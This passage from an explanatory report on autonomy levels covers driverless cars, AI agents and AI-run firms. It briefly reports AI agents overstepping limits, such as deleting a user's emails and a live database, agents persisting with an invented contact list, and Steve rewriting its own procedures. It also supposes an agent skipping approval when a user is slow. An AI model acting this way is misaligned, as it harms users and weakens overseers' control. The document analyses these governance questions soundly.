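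The Act does not use SAE's numbers. Its main test is whether a person has to monitor the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, which is close to the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. It also restricts marketing that could lead drivers to think a car can drive itself when it is not authorised to do so. The government plans to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027. Under an Act of 2018, the car's insurer pays injured people first and can then claim against whoever was at fault.

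UN vehicle regulators have drawn up a regulation for all kinds of automated driving systems, broader than the one on lane keeping. It relies heavily on a safety case, which is the manufacturer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system is safe enough. This approach makes sense for machines that will encounter situations no tester thought of, but regulators must be able to judge the argument.

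### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo has published the most detailed evidence on Level 4 cars. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) reports more than 14 million trips that year, over three times as many as in 2024, and a plan to reach a million a week by the end of 2026. In November 2026 the company was providing a little over half a million a week. It opened to the public in Dallas and Houston in August, and by then anyone could hail one of its cars in more than ten cities. Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa are next, and Waymo also plans to operate in London, Munich and Singapore.

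By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they have had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
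|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the first row, Waymo's cars had about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. All three rows count crashes regardless of fault. The company compiled the figures itself, but from reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. It lists the individual reports so other researchers can repeat the work. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo's own researchers led that study.

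The benchmark is the weakest part of the comparison. Police never hear about many minor human crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% go unreported. That is a national estimate, and the true share may vary by city. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries uses no such correction. The benchmark also varies greatly between cities. Waymo's injury rate is only slightly lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, but the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because San Francisco's human rate is much higher.

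The average human driver is also a fairly low benchmark, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A sober driver in a new car would presumably do better, though it is hard to believe that this explains a 95% reduction. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong.

The benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of all injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. In many of them, a human driver may have run into the Waymo, and better software in the taxi can only partly prevent such crashes.

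Deaths are too rare to compare in this way. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would cause only about three over the distance Waymo has covered. The results also do not transfer to other companies, such as Amazon's Zoox, whose cars use different software. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so Waymo's good record on city streets does not show whether California was right to ban its cars from freeways.

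## AI agents: autonomy as a permission that someone grants

The SAE levels suit cars because driving is a single task, so a carmaker can define an operational design domain and plan a safe stop. Nobody can define such a domain for a general AI agent. The same agent may fix a program and then book a flight, and each new tool, such as a payment card or a customer database, can combine with the others in ways that no developer has tested. A safe stop is also harder to define. A car can pull over, but an agent that stops after paying for a flight and before finding a hotel leaves its user with nowhere to stay.

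*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, explains why agents with a broad remit are hard to approve for use. Ordinary risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities in advance. Assessors can't get one for these agents, so many never leave the trial stage. The usual solution is to narrow what the agent may do until the list becomes possible. This in effect gives the agent an operational design domain, but it also removes much of the agent's usefulness.

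A carmaker also fixes the SAE level of a feature when it designs it, whereas an agent's level can change from one request to the next. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes a public body whose agent emails each incoming document to the right department. When the software has high confidence in its choice of department, the agent sends the document itself. Otherwise it asks a member of staff, so its level of autonomy can differ between two documents that arrive a minute apart. Users may struggle to keep up with such changes. In a study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent summarise, some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

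### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade agents by what the user does. Their example is a request for research on the economic effects of generative AI. The table applies their five levels to a simpler case, in which an employee wants to attend a conference in Sydney.

| Level | User's role | How the trip gets arranged | How the employee can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The employee plans the trip and asks for help with parts of it, such as comparing fares | The agent does nothing until the employee asks or accepts a suggestion |
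| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the employee edits it; one looks for hotels while the other looks for flights | By changing the agent's work directly or taking over |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent makes the arrangements, and asks along the way whether a short walk matters more than a low price | By pausing the agent and requesting changes, though perhaps not by taking over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent arranges everything and stops only if it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to pay | By approving or refusing |
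| L5 | Observer | The agent books and pays, and the employee can read a log | Only with an emergency off-switch |

An L3 agent asks the employee what sort of hotel they want, while an L4 agent picks one and asks for approval. On the older ten-level scale, the L4 agent is at level 5 for paying and level 7 or above for everything else. This split is closer to how people delegate, since they tend to grant permission for some kinds of action and withhold it for others. But "L4" does not specify which actions need approval, so it covers both an agent that asks before every payment and one that asks only before payments above $5,000.

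At L5, the user can stop the agent but not redirect it. Safin and Balta adopt the five levels but let the person intervene at L5, so the same agent could be L5 in their version and lower in the original. A product's name doesn't reliably indicate its level. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, at L2, where the user is a collaborator.

An L4 agent has to recognise when an action is important enough to ask about. The user can list some of these actions beforehand, but not all. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, and judged that they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. Putting the limit in the tool is safer, an approach Safin and Balta call "tool fencing". For example, a payment tool that rejects anything above a set amount will do so even if the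 model doesn't ask first.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives a more exact rule for when to ask. The system estimates the probability that an action fits the request, the evidence, the required procedure and the institution's rules. The agent may act alone only if that probability reaches a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. If the threshold is 90% for a refundable hotel and 99% for a non-refundable flight, an agent that is 95% sure of both would book the hotel and ask about the flight. The rule sensibly ties independence to the stakes, but it needs good estimates, and Reid and colleagues note that language models' stated confidence is often inaccurate.

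### Whether the level is a free choice

Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is separate from capability clearly holds in one direction, because developers can give an agent less autonomy than it could handle. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe two systems whose autonomy their employer, ExxonMobil, deliberately limits. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

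A developer can raise an unreliable agent's autonomy by letting it run unsupervised, but then nobody will be there to correct its errors. Safin and Balta therefore see autonomy as tied in practice to what an agent can do. A designer who removes human checks must either restrict the agent's tools or use a better model, and a job that needs approvals with a weak model may need none with a strong one. For example, the designers of the public body's document system considered having staff confirm every email, then dropped that step as the software became more accurate.

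The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy, which they call an assisted evaluation, also partly measures capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its score reaches a threshold, it is rated L5. If not, a user helps, at first only with approvals, then with advice, then by sharing the work, until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. If the developer installs a better model and changes nothing else, the agent will probably need less help and receive a higher level, although nobody decided to give it more autonomy. An agent designed to wait for approval would presumably stall without it, so design affects the result too, but the test doesn't separate autonomy from capability as it was supposed to.

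Developers still choose the level, even if capability limits which choices are sensible, so this is a fairly mild correction. A more serious objection is that users cannot meaningfully supervise what they cannot follow. An approver who can't judge a request has to accept it on trust or refuse it blindly. If the approver always accepts, the agent is nominally at L4 but works almost as if it were at L5. The real level would then depend on the user's understanding, which the developer does not control and which a more capable agent is more likely to exceed.

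Feng and colleagues concede part of this. They ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at L4, and they suggest that L5 may sometimes be justified because the information is so complex that a user's involvement would add errors. ExxonMobil's advisory system has a similar problem. Engineers need it because there are so many reports, which also makes them unlikely to check its advice against all of them.

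The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply equally to every decision, because people can often judge a result without following the work behind it. The employee can notice that the chosen flight leaves from the wrong city without knowing how the agent compared 400 flights. Approval works much less well when the consequences appear late or only an expert could foresee them, as with a five-year supply contract. Delegating a wider range of decisions therefore tends to weaken approval as a control, even if the agent asks just as often.

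### Scales that measure more than independence

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score each system from 0 to 5 on four properties. They adapt the autonomy scale from the SAE levels. The other three properties are efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity (how elaborate an aim it can pursue) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). Their examples include AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and two old language models.

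| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo taxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo could do nothing worse than lose a game. They differ in efficacy, the closest of the four scores to scope. Efficacy combines a system's degree of control with the kind of environment it acts in. In effect, a system gets 1, 2 or 3 points for slight, intermediate or comprehensive control, plus 0 for a simulated environment, 1 for one it can affect only through people, or 2 for the physical world. Systems that only observe get an efficacy score of 0.

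Oddly, this arithmetic gives total control of a simulation a score of 3, the same as slight control of something physical. An agent that transfers a company's money fits none of the three environments, since it needs no human intermediary and touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scores heuristics and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, all of which would help in assessing agents that make payments. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are contained and its capabilities are limited and aligned, while *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) rejects it outright.

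An earlier paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), ranks progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a broad range of human-level abilities. Like OpenAI's five stages, which end with AI that can do an organisation's work, its ranking is based mainly on capability. The paper also sets out six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. These names describe the AI's role, so a "consultant" here is an AI that a person consults, while for Feng and colleagues it is a person whom the AI consults.

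Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose which level to use. They expected fully autonomous personal assistants to need a system well beyond expert level, and their definition of the top level assumes that the system acts in line with people's wishes and consults them when it should. People have already given agents broad permissions without waiting for such systems. Reid and colleagues mention a director of alignment at Meta who watched her agent delete all her emails, and a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database. Because Morris and colleagues' scale defines full autonomy partly by good behaviour, it has no obvious place for agents that have full permission but behave badly.

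Zheng and colleagues address that case by rating permission and capability separately. Their allowed autonomy levels run from A1 to A5.

| Level | Nickname | What people do | Scope | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Call the agent for each task | One task | An error that the caller can correct |
| A2 | Instructions on | Ask for advice and act on it | Support for a decision | Bad advice |
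| A3 | Eyes on | Supervise, with approvals or ways to undo actions | A workflow | An unwanted action |
| A4 | Mind on | Set the goal and the limits | A system | A badly specified goal, perhaps with irreversible results |
| A5 | Mind off | Set policies | The organisation | A breakdown in governance |

Reviewers first rate what the system can do, from C1 to C5. This rating caps its autonomy level, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. The reviewers then consider whether the risk is acceptable and, if it is not, choose a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign. The drilling-data system is rated C4 but runs at A3, and the advisory system is rated C3 but runs at A2. These examples show that a company can apply the framework, but two cases chosen by its designers are little evidence that it prevents accidents.

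At A5, people write policies in advance, and the agents make and carry out decisions within them. No one supervises the individual steps, and there is no routine way to undo them. The organisation remains accountable. Zheng and colleagues compare an agent capable of this to a plant manager, and give a self-running supply chain as an example. They expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

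Unlike the older scales, this one includes scope, but it ties each degree of independence to a single scope. A thermostat, for example, has the independence of A5 but the scope of A1. An agent that drafts a company's five-year plan for the board to approve has a much wider scope than one that recommends a restaurant, but both are at A2. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within tight limits, but their table has no level for such a system.

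### Autonomy certificates

A company that lets other firms' agents place orders may want to know how independently those agents act. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for this purpose. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Other agents could read the certificate. A third party would issue it, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a commercial firm, or METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

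The developer would give the certificate issuer a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The issuer would then run private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for changes.

The assisted evaluation measures how little help an agent needs, so it would not be enough to certify that the agent never acts more independently than it is allowed to. An agent could pass every test with no help beyond its user's approvals, and still skip an approval later when the user is slow to reply. The issuer would have to test situations like that, where the agent could finish sooner by not asking.

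*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy, but leaves the numbers to engineers. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would certify agents for particular tasks, so permission to compare products would not include permission to buy one. Its standards would be stricter for actions that are irreversible, expensive or harmful to outsiders if they go wrong. Certifying tasks seems better than certifying only a level of autonomy, because the certificate would also cover scope.

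Any new tool or change of environment could invalidate a certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, though small changes might get a faster review. Because models change every few months, developers could be renewing certificates constantly. *Soei* (2026) proposes an automatic version of certification for coding agents. An agent earns a level of autonomy for one class of task by passing tests, and loses it if later results get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

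Even an accurate certificate would be a poor measure of danger. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. If someone is ready to give that approval, the risks are similar. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, add separate scores for the scope of an agent's decisions, whether people can undo them, and ten other factors. But their method puts every L5 agent in the highest risk tier regardless of its other scores, so Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator agent would be in the same tier as one that makes bank transfers.

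### When agents direct other agents

Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the risk tier of its riskiest member. That is a reasonable minimum, but the group can be riskier than any of its members. In ExxonMobil's drilling-data system, each specialised agent is only C3, but together they are C4 because a supervising agent can break a request to find and fix gaps into steps and pass those to the others. Zheng and colleagues therefore rate the whole system. Safin and Balta add that replacing a person with an agent at one step makes the whole process more autonomous, even if none of the existing agents changes.

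Reid and colleagues likewise want developers to test agents together, since agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. They describe a 2025 incident in the AI Village, a public experiment where models from several companies share files and a chat. One model invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for it while people told them it was not real.

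Approval can fail in a similar way. This example adds an approval step to a travel case from Reid and colleagues. A contractor asks the company's office assistant, an AI agent, for a trip to Sydney. The assistant passes the request to a booking agent that can spend the company's money. The booking agent has an L4 certificate, so it must get its user's approval before it pays. But Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the request, human or AI, so the approval would come from the assistant.

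The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office, as most travellers are, and proposes a business-class flight from there. The contractor's message doesn't specify an airport or a class, so the assistant finds no conflict when it checks the proposal against the message. It approves the proposal, and the booking agent pays. The booking agent has complied with its certificate, but no person has approved the purchase. From the contractor's point of view, the two agents together work at L5.

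The assistant was a poor check because it had only the information in the message. Adding a second AI approver might not help much. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A simpler remedy is a form with compulsory fields for the airport and class. The booking agent would find them empty and send the question back to the contractor, who knows the answer.

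The assistant may also have had no authority to approve the spending. Security engineers call this kind of failure a "confused deputy", in which an agent without permission gets an agent with permission to act on its behalf. Under Reid and colleagues' rule, a request from another agent never proves authorisation, so the system must check at each sensitive action whether someone with the authority has sanctioned it. Some proposed rules are looser. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lets an agent at the middle level act after human approval "or equivalent external confirmation", which could be read to include another agent's approval.

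Suppose instead that the company has authorised the assistant to approve trips costing up to $2,000. The approval is then valid, and a person has decided the limit rather than the individual trip. This may be sensible, but an accurate certificate would record that the two agents can spend up to $2,000 a trip without a person's approval. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists ways to restrict such authority: it can expire, pass through only a fixed number of agents, require several approvers, or shrink each time one agent hands it to another.

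If several people have a say, the company must also decide whether it needs approval from all of them or from any one. *SARC* (2026) warns against letting software assume that one is enough. The contractor's request could then authorise the trip without approval from the manager who controls the budget.

Engineers have no settled rule for what must carry over when one agent delegates to another. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists authority, budget, constraints, accountability and the power to revoke among the open questions. Revocation matters most at L5, where the off-switch is the user's only control. If someone shuts down an agent that has started others, they may keep running unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend that the shutdown signal pass to every agent in the chain, and that each agent have a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

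## From doing tasks to running an organisation

In the travel example, the booking agent and the office assistant both worked on a trip that a person had asked for. An AI that ran the company would also decide whether contractors should travel, or whether to use them at all. An AI-run organisation is a firm or other body in which AI makes the general management decisions, whether or not the organisation employs people. General management means deciding what each part of an organisation should do and what resources it should get.

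A firm can be heavily automated without being AI-run. *AI is the Strategy* (2025), which analyses "autonomous business models", excludes firms with automated assembly lines and accounting software if their big decisions still depend on human judgement. Conversely, an AI could run a removals firm whose employees carry every box by hand.

### Five kinds of management decision

General management consists largely of choosing sub-goals, allocating money, hiring and directing people or other AI agents, making contracts, and changing the organisation's procedures. Autonomy scales built on a single task cover none of these activities.

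Choosing sub-goals means deciding, for example, whether to seek a profit by raising prices or by opening on Sundays. Most later scales take the goal as given, as the ten levels for undersea work do. Feng and colleagues use the same user request at all five of their levels. This makes the levels easy to compare, but the level can't then depend on who chose the request. The SAE levels have the same limit, since the driving task excludes choosing a destination.

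Allocating money means comparing unlike things, such as a new freezer and a month of advertising. Most scales take the budget as given and consider only whether a person approves each payment. Safin and Balta come closer to covering allocation because they also grade an agent's "agency", meaning what it can perceive and affect with the tools and information available to it. Their lowest level covers agents that only reason about material someone gives them, and their highest covers agents that can take actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments. But an agent that can pay one $20 invoice would be at the same top level as one that controls the company's whole bank account.

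People usually direct AI systems, but an AI can also direct people. Feng and colleagues' scale covers only the agent's user, so it leaves out someone like a shop assistant who gets her shifts from an AI and may have no way to correct it.

An autonomy scale can record that a person approved a five-year lease, but not that the lease restricts what the firm can do for the next five years. Safin and Balta point out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. A person's approval therefore doesn't make the lease any easier to cancel.

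An autonomy rating describes one division of work between person and machine. If an AI can rewrite procedures, including the rule for when it must ask permission, it can change its own rating.

Some scales include scope but mix it with independence. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, a system that performs a single automated task scores 1 and a system that performs a range of them scores 2, even if people are equally involved in both. In Lassiter and Bent's summary of the scale, a fully autonomous system at the top level can perform all tasks without oversight. That level combines the widest scope with the most independence, so the scale can't describe a system that has only one of them.

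An AI-run organisation need not involve all five kinds of decision. For example, a shop that needs no staff makes no hiring decisions. A reasonable threshold is that AI makes most of the decisions that do arise, and that any people who approve its choices rarely change them. Whether AI runs an organisation is a matter of judgement, as is whether a founder or a hired manager really runs a company.

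An AI-run organisation can still have a human owner. The owner's authority matters a great deal for safety, but it is a separate question from who makes the decisions. Shareholders can usually get rid of a human chief executive, yet few people would conclude that the shareholders manage the firm. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), however, reserves the word "autonomous" for agents over which nobody retains authority. Under this definition, an agent whose goals an owner can still revoke or override is only a delegate, wherever the goals came from, so few AI-run firms would be autonomous.

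### Doing the work and being in charge

In July 2024 OpenAI gave its staff a list of five stages of AI progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists them as chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people do, agents that take actions, innovators that help with invention, and "organizations", meaning AI that can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at the first stage and close to the second.

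Axios objected, fairly, that none of OpenAI's stages mentions AI acting without human direction. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, points out that OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence describes an autonomous system, yet the term is missing from the stages. Axios made the same objection to the Google DeepMind ranking by Morris and colleagues, but wrongly, because that paper has separate levels of autonomy.

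The fifth stage describes what an AI can do and leaves open who is in charge. An AI might do all the work of an accountancy firm while a human partner chooses the clients, sets the fees and decides whether to open a second office. The AI would have reached the fifth stage, but the firm would not be AI-run. A much weaker AI could be in charge of the removals firm if the owner gave it the bank account and told the staff to follow its instructions, though it might manage the firm badly. Companies already make this distinction for their employees. Zheng and colleagues observe that someone fully able to do a job alone may still have to ask permission first.

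The order of the stages is also doubtful. Many people run grocery shops well without having a doctorate or having invented anything, so an AI might be able to manage a small organisation before it could innovate.

### From assisting directors to replacing them

Legal scholars have paid more attention to who decides. Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* separates three steps by who holds the decision rights. "Assisted" AI carries out specific tasks, and people keep all the rights. With "augmented" AI, people and machines share them. "Autonomous" AI holds all of them, either because people have come to trust it or because the decisions need more speed or data than people can handle. Möslein treats the steps as points on a continuum, but for company law he reduces them to one distinction, between supporting directors and replacing them. He expects AI to matter most in the boardroom because boards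 make a company's most complex decisions, while shareholders mostly choose between two options, such as voting yes or no.

Company law already separates tasks from management. According to Möslein, directors may delegate a great deal to employees, but courts in New Zealand and the United States have held that they can't delegate management itself. Swiss legislative materials define the work a board must keep as setting strategic goals, choosing the means to reach them, and checking progress. These rules cover delegating decisions to people and don't settle whether an AI could legally do a director's job.

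Möslein also considers whether directors could have a duty to use AI. Directors must inform themselves before they decide, so if AI makes better predictions than their staff, the law might come to require them to obtain those predictions. A board could then become dependent on AI without deciding to give up authority.

In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, the Oxford law professors Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) expected the first companies run entirely by AI to be very small, with business so limited that a system worse than people at many things could still manage it. One of their examples is a company that exists only to hold financial assets and issue securities. Another is a driverless taxi that is legally its own company, a subsidiary of the taxi firm. The algorithm would send the car to customers, process their orders and bill them. The car would still be at SAE Level 4, since all the extra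 decisions are outside the driving task. The parent firm would gain productivity, see each taxi's business more clearly, and limit its losses if a taxi caused an expensive accident.

Armour and Eidenmüller argue that goal-setting would then become the central question. Human managers have their own interests, and much of company law tries to stop them from pursuing these at the shareholders' expense. Algorithms, they claim, pursue whatever goal someone sets, so the main risk is a badly chosen goal. German law requires a company's management board to act in the company's best interests, which leaves the board a lot of room for judgement. To turn this into a goal for an algorithm, someone must decide how much the share price counts, over what period, and what to do when goals conflict. Armour and Eidenmüller ask whether anyone would want an AI-run company to operate a nuclear power plant mainly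 to raise its short-term share price.

One proposal is that the law should define a range of permitted objectives. Founders would declare that their company's algorithm stays within this range, and a company that went outside it would have to close.

They are right that the choice of goal matters more when there is no human manager to interpret it sensibly. But the claim that algorithms simply pursue the goals they are set fits today's language models less well. These models interpret instructions in words rather than maximising a formula written by the owner, and they may misread the instructions or lose track of them halfway through a long job. An owner could therefore set a bad goal and also have an AI manager that fails to follow it. On the other hand, a language model told to run the power plant for profit might well consider safety even if nobody had mentioned it. A register of permitted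 objectives would be harder to enforce for such a model, because the declared objective would only partly determine what the model did.

### Skyfall's plan

In July 2026 Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it would buy a small software company for up to $1 million and have an AI double the company's revenue within six months. People would only sign the purchase documents, set up the AI systems and bank accounts, and file tax and regulatory papers. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). If Skyfall had done exactly this, the business would clearly have been AI-run.

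By 9 November Skyfall AI had bought three small digital businesses and put them under a network of AI agents called Steve. According to the company, Steve uses a model of the business, written as computer code, to estimate the effects of possible actions. For instance, it might compare a cheap advertising campaign that attracts many visitors with one aimed at people likely to buy. It later checks its forecast against the result and revises the model.

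Before each action, a separate component checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers against a list of rules. It then lets Steve act, lets Steve act and notify the owner, asks the owner for approval, or blocks the action. An owner could, for example, let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. The owner sets some of these rules, and the system learns others. The learned rules need monitoring, because a system that learns when to ask for approval partly sets its own level of autonomy. Skyfall says that the owner stays in charge of goals and permissions.

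Steve has already changed its own procedures. During a website update, a growth agent gave an engineering agent the job of publishing the changes, and the two kept passing it back and forth. Neither took responsibility, and one lacked the access it needed. Steve then changed its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

The early results are mixed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business's monthly revenue rose by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. The third business had joined only a week earlier. Skyfall supplied the figures and did not name the businesses. It had run the first two for just over two months, and revenue at very small firms can jump for many reasons. Skyfall nevertheless plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups.

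The role of people has changed more clearly than the revenue. In July Skyfall left them little beyond paperwork, but in November it described a human owner who sets the direction and makes "business-critical decisions". It still calls Steve the world's first AI chief executive. Whether that is accurate depends on which decisions need the owner's approval. Steve runs the businesses within limits if the owner approves only a few large purchases a year, but is closer to an assistant if the owner approves every price change. Skyfall promised public dashboards listing goals and decisions. A count of how often the owner refused or changed a proposal would settle the question better than any revenue figure.

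### Degree and scope together

Safin and Balta plot autonomy against agency and name the four corners of their chart. A "baseline" system has little of either. A "supertool" can take powerful actions, but only when a person triggers each one. An "autonomous monitor" works alone but can only read outside sources, for example to report on new legislation. A "transformative agent" takes consequential actions alone. The table below keeps autonomy as the vertical axis but replaces agency with scope of delegation, which covers the range of decisions a system can make as well as the tools it can use.

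| | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| **High degree of autonomy** | Thermostat; driverless taxi | AI managing a shop without routine approval |
| **Low degree of autonomy** | Coding agent whose user approves each command | AI that drafts a firm's budget and hiring plans for a board to decide |

In the bottom left corner, someone sees each action before it happens, and the main drawback is the time this takes them. The coding agent moves up when its user lets it work unattended. If the user then asks it to take over a company's whole software budget, it moves right as well.

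Systems in the top left corner rely on limits instead of supervision. The taxi belongs further to the right than the thermostat because it can kill someone, even though it makes only one kind of decision. This shows a weakness in the scope axis, which combines the range of decisions a system makes with the harm they can do. The two usually rise together in a business, though not in the power plant's cooling system.

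A firm in the bottom right corner, where people decide everything, could still drift up towards greater AI autonomy without changing any of its rules. A board that votes on a budget drafted by an AI sees only the options the AI included, and it may study the tenth budget less carefully than the first.

AI-run organisations are in the top right corner. Some of their contracts would still bind the owner after the AI had gone. Safin and Balta call their version of this corner a theoretical target, and their example is an agent that handles a procurement or contract filing from start to finish. An AI-run firm would also decide which contracts to seek. Handing over a whole business to an AI also goes against Safin and Balta's advice to restrict an agent's tools when people withdraw their checks.

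A single scale can't represent all four corners. On this chart, Zheng and colleagues' levels run diagonally from the bottom left to A5 at the top right.

### Hard cases

Ride-hailing apps assign trips to drivers, set fares and can shut out drivers whose ratings fall too low. An app may direct thousands of people who have never met a manager, so it has a high degree of autonomy in one of the five kinds of decision. The company's executives still choose which cities to enter, how to spend its money and what goals to give the app, so the company is not AI-run. It would be closer to AI-run if the executives gave the app a profit target and let it work out the pay formula and the grounds for dismissal. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work requires a person to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, which lowers the app's autonomy over the decision that can hurt a driver most. The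 definition of an AI-run company does not measure how harshly software can treat workers, and it may matter little to a driver whether the executives are human.

A blockchain organisation keeps its money and rules in programs on a shared ledger, and the programs pay out automatically when certain conditions are met. Buterin's *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014) helped to popularise the idea. Walden's *DAOs 2.0* quotes a definition from that year, in which such an organisation exists autonomously but hires people for work that the software can't do. If the code is fixed, the organisation only carries out choices that its programmers made earlier, so it is more like a thermostat than an AI-run organisation. Armour and Eidenmüller also leave blockchains out of their analysis because somebody still has to make the decisions a blockchain executes. A blockchain organisation with fixed code can also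 be very hard to stop, and if nobody can change its code, nobody retains authority over it.

In practice, many of these organisations depend on votes by their token holders. Walden compares those founded between 2020 and 2022 to co-operatives. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that Buterin now considers such voting inefficient and easy to capture, and that he suggests AI could help with decision fatigue. If most holders let AI models vote for them, an organisation could become AI-run without any change to its code.

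Trading firms let software buy and sell faster than any person could follow. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that trading algorithms do not form a society of their own, because they rigidly execute strategies that their firms programmed. On this view, the trades carry out the firms' decisions. The argument is weaker for a fund whose software learns its own strategies. Such software seems to allocate all the money, but investing clients' money is the service the fund sells, much as driving is the service a taxi provides. The partners still decide how much risk to take, whom to employ and when to switch the software off. German law also requires firms that trade by algorithm to set limits on trading and to prevent faulty orders, as Möslein explains. The fund would be AI-run only if the software also made the partners' decisions.

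The last case is a company whose human director signs whatever the AI proposes. An AI may decide everything there without having a job title, so titles are a poor guide to how much an AI controls. Even an AI with a grand title may decide very little. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm called Vital had joined its board. Möslein found that Vital was never legally a director and had only observer status, although the press had reported that it would vote on investments. A collaborator of the firm admitted that it wasn't really AI yet. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) lists several later appointments, including Tang Yu, an AI with the title of chief executive at a Chinese technology company.

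On Feng and colleagues' scale, the signing director is an approver. A year without a refusal would be suspicious, but it could also mean the proposals were good. The owner could find out by slipping in a few bad ones, such as a lease at twice the market rent. If the director signed those too, the company would be run by AI, even though its official records named a human director. Under the rules Möslein describes, that director would still have had a duty to supervise the AI and understand roughly how it worked.

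## What happened when AI systems were given businesses to run

Researchers have tested AI managers on both simulated and real businesses. A simulation can cover a year or more and be rerun under the same conditions, but its customers and suppliers are software. Trials with real businesses involve real customers, but most have lasted only days or weeks. In nearly all of these experiments, a model made almost every management decision, so the businesses were AI-run organisations, although people could shut them down.

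### A year with a vending machine

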